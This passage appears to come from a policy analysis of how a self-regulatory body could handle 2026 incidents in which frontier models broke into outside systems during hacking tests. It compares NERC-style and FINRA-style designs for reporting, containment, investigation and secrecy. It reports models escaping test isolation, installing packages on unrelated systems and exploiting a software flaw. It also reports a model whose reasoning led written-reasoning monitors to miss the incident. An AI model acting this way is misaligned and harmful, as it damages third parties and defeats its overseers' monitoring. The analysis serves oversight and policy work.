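It is still unclear whether the EU rules cover break-ins during testing. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the AI Act required the report OpenAI filed. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that developers did have to report the Hugging Face break-in but might not have to report future incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on the later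 RubyGems incident, although it was in contact with the AI Office. One difficulty may be that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, which is when developers run many of their most dangerous tests.

In October, the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases.

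A federal reporting duty may follow. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours.

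All these reports go to governments, and the rules do not require a developer to warn its competitors or the company its model broke into. The rules also lack a firewall between incident reporting and enforcement. California exempts the reports from public-records laws, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, but its emergency office may pass them to other agencies. New York's financial regulator must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer.

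### A hypothetical body gets the first call

Suppose that in July 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all belonged to an incident-response body with compulsory membership. In a NERC-type design, reports would go to a center whose staff, like the E-ISAC's, may not tell enforcement staff what they learn. In a FINRA-type design, reports would go to examiners who can demand records and start disciplinary cases. The real organizations mix these functions, since NERC also fines companies and FINRA also runs a threat-sharing center.

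Anthropic found suspicious test runs on a Thursday, confirmed the break-ins on Friday, and notified Irregular and the victims on Monday. A center with a 24-hour watch could have taken a call on Thursday night. The caller could have shared guesses that later proved wrong without giving evidence to an enforcer. Examiners would probably have heard later, after lawyers had removed the guesses from the draft report.

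Examiners would be more useful for cases a developer had missed or preferred not to mention. They could have ordered every member to search its old test runs and show how it had searched. Anthropic found its January case only because it had agreed to an outside review, so a center that relied on voluntary reports might never have learned of it.

Neither design could have received a report until someone looked, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. On the grid, CRISP addresses this problem by monitoring utilities' networks. An AI equivalent could scan test records for signs of internet access. That seems feasible, because in its wider search Anthropic filtered its records automatically and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

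### Rating the incident before anyone understands it

The hypothetical body would next have to decide how serious the break-ins were. Gomez and colleagues' criteria call for immediate escalation when the developer loses control, even if nobody has been harmed. But the body would at first have to rely on the developer's account, and Anthropic's first account turned out too favorable.

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend). The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. Its researchers then restarted the models from points in the records, changed the evidence they saw, and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that the internet was real.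 Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. A self-regulatory body could reduce this conflict between speed and accuracy by issuing a provisional rating within hours and revising it as evidence arrived. For the revisions, it would need the complete records and a copy of the model to experiment on. Its examiners could insist on both, while a center without legal powers could only request them.

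The firewall would make a revision like Anthropic's easier. A developer can blame an operational failure partly on its contractor, but recklessness is a fault in its own product. If examiners had been reading, Anthropic's lawyers might well have advised it to keep its July version. Anthropic corrected itself publicly without a firewall, but METR was about to examine the same records and might have reached the harsher conclusion anyway.

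### Warning other developers, and the victims

Other developers learned of the danger fairly quickly without an official body. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular had notified the relevant developers by the end of July. A center might have saved a few days, and it would have been more dependable, because the warnings began with one company's decision to publish.

A NERC-type body could also have required every member to answer an alert. It might have asked them whether any test computers had internet access, how far back they had searched, and what they had found. If members had answered truthfully within two weeks, the center would have known about Google's cases a month before the public did. Examiners could have asked the same questions and checked the answers against the records, but each member would have treated the alert as the start of an examination.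 Anonymity would be weak in either design, since developers that share a tester can often guess which rival had the problem.

The affected companies are harder to fit into either template, because they would not have been members. The E-ISAC and FINRA's Fusion Center both exist mainly to warn firms in their own industries. Copying the E-ISAC's confidentiality rule exactly could also hinder the response. Staff may not identify a reporting company without its consent, but a victim can hardly search its network properly without learning when the AI model got in and what it did. The developer might refuse consent for fear of a lawsuit, and Bot Mutiny already lists a lawsuit in its tracker of the OpenAI incidents.

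An AI body would therefore need a rule requiring developers to notify victims, and permission to notify them itself if a developer delayed. Finding victims can also take time. For example, the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package had no dealings with Anthropic. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could help find companies like these.

### Who can stop the model

The people running the real tests stopped them without an outside order. A hypothetical center could have helped by telling other developers to pause similar tests, but it would not have stopped Anthropic's tests any sooner.

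The body would matter more if a developer decided that the break-in was a fluke and kept testing. The body could issue a NERC-type alert recommending a pause and requiring a reply, but the developer could reply that it disagreed. NERC offers no model for stronger action, because utilities and the government handle containment on the grid, as they did with Volt Typhoon.

A FINRA-type body could try to suspend the developer's tests. A pause in testing would harm a company much less than expulsion from its industry, but a court might still want a government official to approve an urgent order first. Both designs therefore need a government official who can act at night, which neither NERC nor FINRA provides.

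The quickest fix in July was to correct Irregular's test environments, which protected several developers at once. The body would have had no direct authority over Irregular, because Irregular trains no frontier models. But the body could have told its members to stop using Irregular's environments until someone had checked them. That would probably have been enough to get Irregular to correct them, since a testing company depends on its customers.

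### Finding out why it happened

Several companies had reason to blame one another. Meta pointed to Irregular's misconfiguration, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. An investigator would need the instructions and messages from both the developers and Irregular to determine who was responsible.

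A firewalled center would depend on cooperation to get the testing records. Examiners could demand them from members but not from Irregular, though a body could solve this by requiring members to include a clause in every testing contract that gives it access to the records. FINRA-type examiners would probably get more documents, while the center would probably get franker interviews.

METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a third arrangement. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and employees may share confidential information with it, but it cannot punish anyone. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but a less willing developer could let the contract expire when the findings became embarrassing. A legal right of access would prevent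 this without changing the rest of the arrangement.

### From lesson to rule, and from rule to fine

Some lessons were simple enough to become rules at once. A developer testing a model's hacking ability without safeguards should check that the computers are isolated before the test, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor the test as it runs. Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements for outside testers, but its decisions don't bind anyone else.

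NERC's data center standards took about eight months to reach FERC, which was fast for NERC. Under a FINRA-type emergency procedure, the isolation check could have become binding within days if the supervising agency had agreed. The people drafting the check would also have known the details of the break-ins. A firewalled center would pass on only general findings, which would be enough to draft a simple rule but perhaps not a technical one.

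Rules written quickly, however, can require safeguards that later prove inadequate. A committee writing rules in July might have required developers to run software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic later tested new monitors of this kind on the summer's cases. They missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying one, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the model's surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably. An emergency rule should therefore expire after a few months unless the body confirms it.

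The grounds for a fine are harder to identify, because the hypothetical body had no rule on isolation in July and a FINRA-type examiner could not have charged anyone with breaking one. There would be a stronger case for penalizing a developer that hid a break-in or did not tell a victim about it. In the firewalled design, enforcement staff would have to learn of such conduct from someone other than the center, such as the victim or an employee.

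The law could make an exception for developers that ignore an alert or lie in their reply. The center could report that conduct to enforcement staff while keeping the contents of honest reports to itself, and a company that reported promptly would keep its protection. The fines would also have to be larger than they are now. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, while the large developers subject to these fines have annual revenues above $500 million.

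### Public weights and foreign developers

All of these steps depend on somebody controlling the model. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer can't switch those copies off. A FINRA-type penalty might deter the developer from publishing the next model's weights. A center could warn likely targets and describe how an attack looks from the victim's side, which is roughly what the E-ISAC does about hackers it can't arrest. Neither the penalty nor the warnings could contain the incident the way Anthropic did when it stopped its tests.

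The European AI Office can question two American companies because they want to sell in Europe, and a US body could use access to the American market to question foreign developers in the same way. This leverage works for audits, where a delay of a few weeks is tolerable. It is less useful in an emergency, particularly if the developer doesn't sell in the United States or its government tells it not to answer.

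Allied governments could help fill this gap. The UK institute found dangerous behavior by American models and made its announcement five days after Anthropic's. A US body would need a way to send and receive such reports privately. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose reserving seats in the system for allied governments, which they expect to be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body.

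### When the findings are secret

The same paper points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. A body that investigated frontier models would produce them regularly, and foreign spies would want its files. OpenAI's models, for example, escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Security agencies might want to keep such a flaw secret until the software's maker had fixed it, or for longer if they could use it themselves.

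Nguyen and colleagues would handle this with tiered disclosure: ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for people with security clearances. They want the tiers defined from the first day because officials tend to classify more and more when there are no set limits. A small group with clearances inside the intelligence agencies would help evaluators improve their tests but would not write them. Google similarly suggests that its proposed organization could employ people with clearances.

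The proposal concerns evaluations. To work for incidents, it would need a separate tier for the victims of a break-in, containing what they must know to repair their systems. They would learn too little from a public rating, and they are neither the developer nor holders of security clearances. Other developers need something similar. CRISP already does this for the grid by turning classified intelligence into warnings that utilities can use.

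Anthropic improvised a version of tiered disclosure. It published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could study it. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organizations affected, but gave METR access to them. But the company under investigation chose what the public would see. A self-regulatory body could make the same choices with less to gain from leaving out details that make the company look bad, though it would need a deadline for its unclassified warning so that a dispute over secrecy didn't delay it.

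### What the center could not do without

A center that handled these incidents would need at least the following, along with secure funding.

| Step | Minimum power or protection | Where the response stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A duty to report a suspected loss of control, even if nobody is hurt | Developers can lawfully keep cases like these to themselves |
| Report | A firewall written into law that also binds the supervising agency | Lawyers hold back the first call |
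| Severity | Access to complete records and to the model | Staff can only repeat the developer's account |
| Warning | Power to make members answer an alert | Nobody knows which other developers have the same fault |
| Warning | Permission to tell victims which model attacked them, and when | Victims don't know what to repair |
| Warning | A deadline for an unclassified version | The warning waits for officials to agree on what is secret |
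| Containment | A government official on call who can order a pause | A developer that disagrees carries on |
| Investigation | A right to evidence from members and their testers | Each company blames the other, and nobody can check |
| Rule change | An agency that can approve a temporary rule within days | The lesson remains advice |
| Penalty | Fines for silence and false answers, but not for honest reports | Keeping quiet is the safest choice |

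Developers could grant some of these by contract before Congress acts. They could give the center access to their records and models, as Anthropic did for METR, require their testers to cooperate, and agree in advance that the center may contact victims. A contract cannot bind federal agencies to a firewall or give an official the power to order a pause, and it covers only the developers that sign it.
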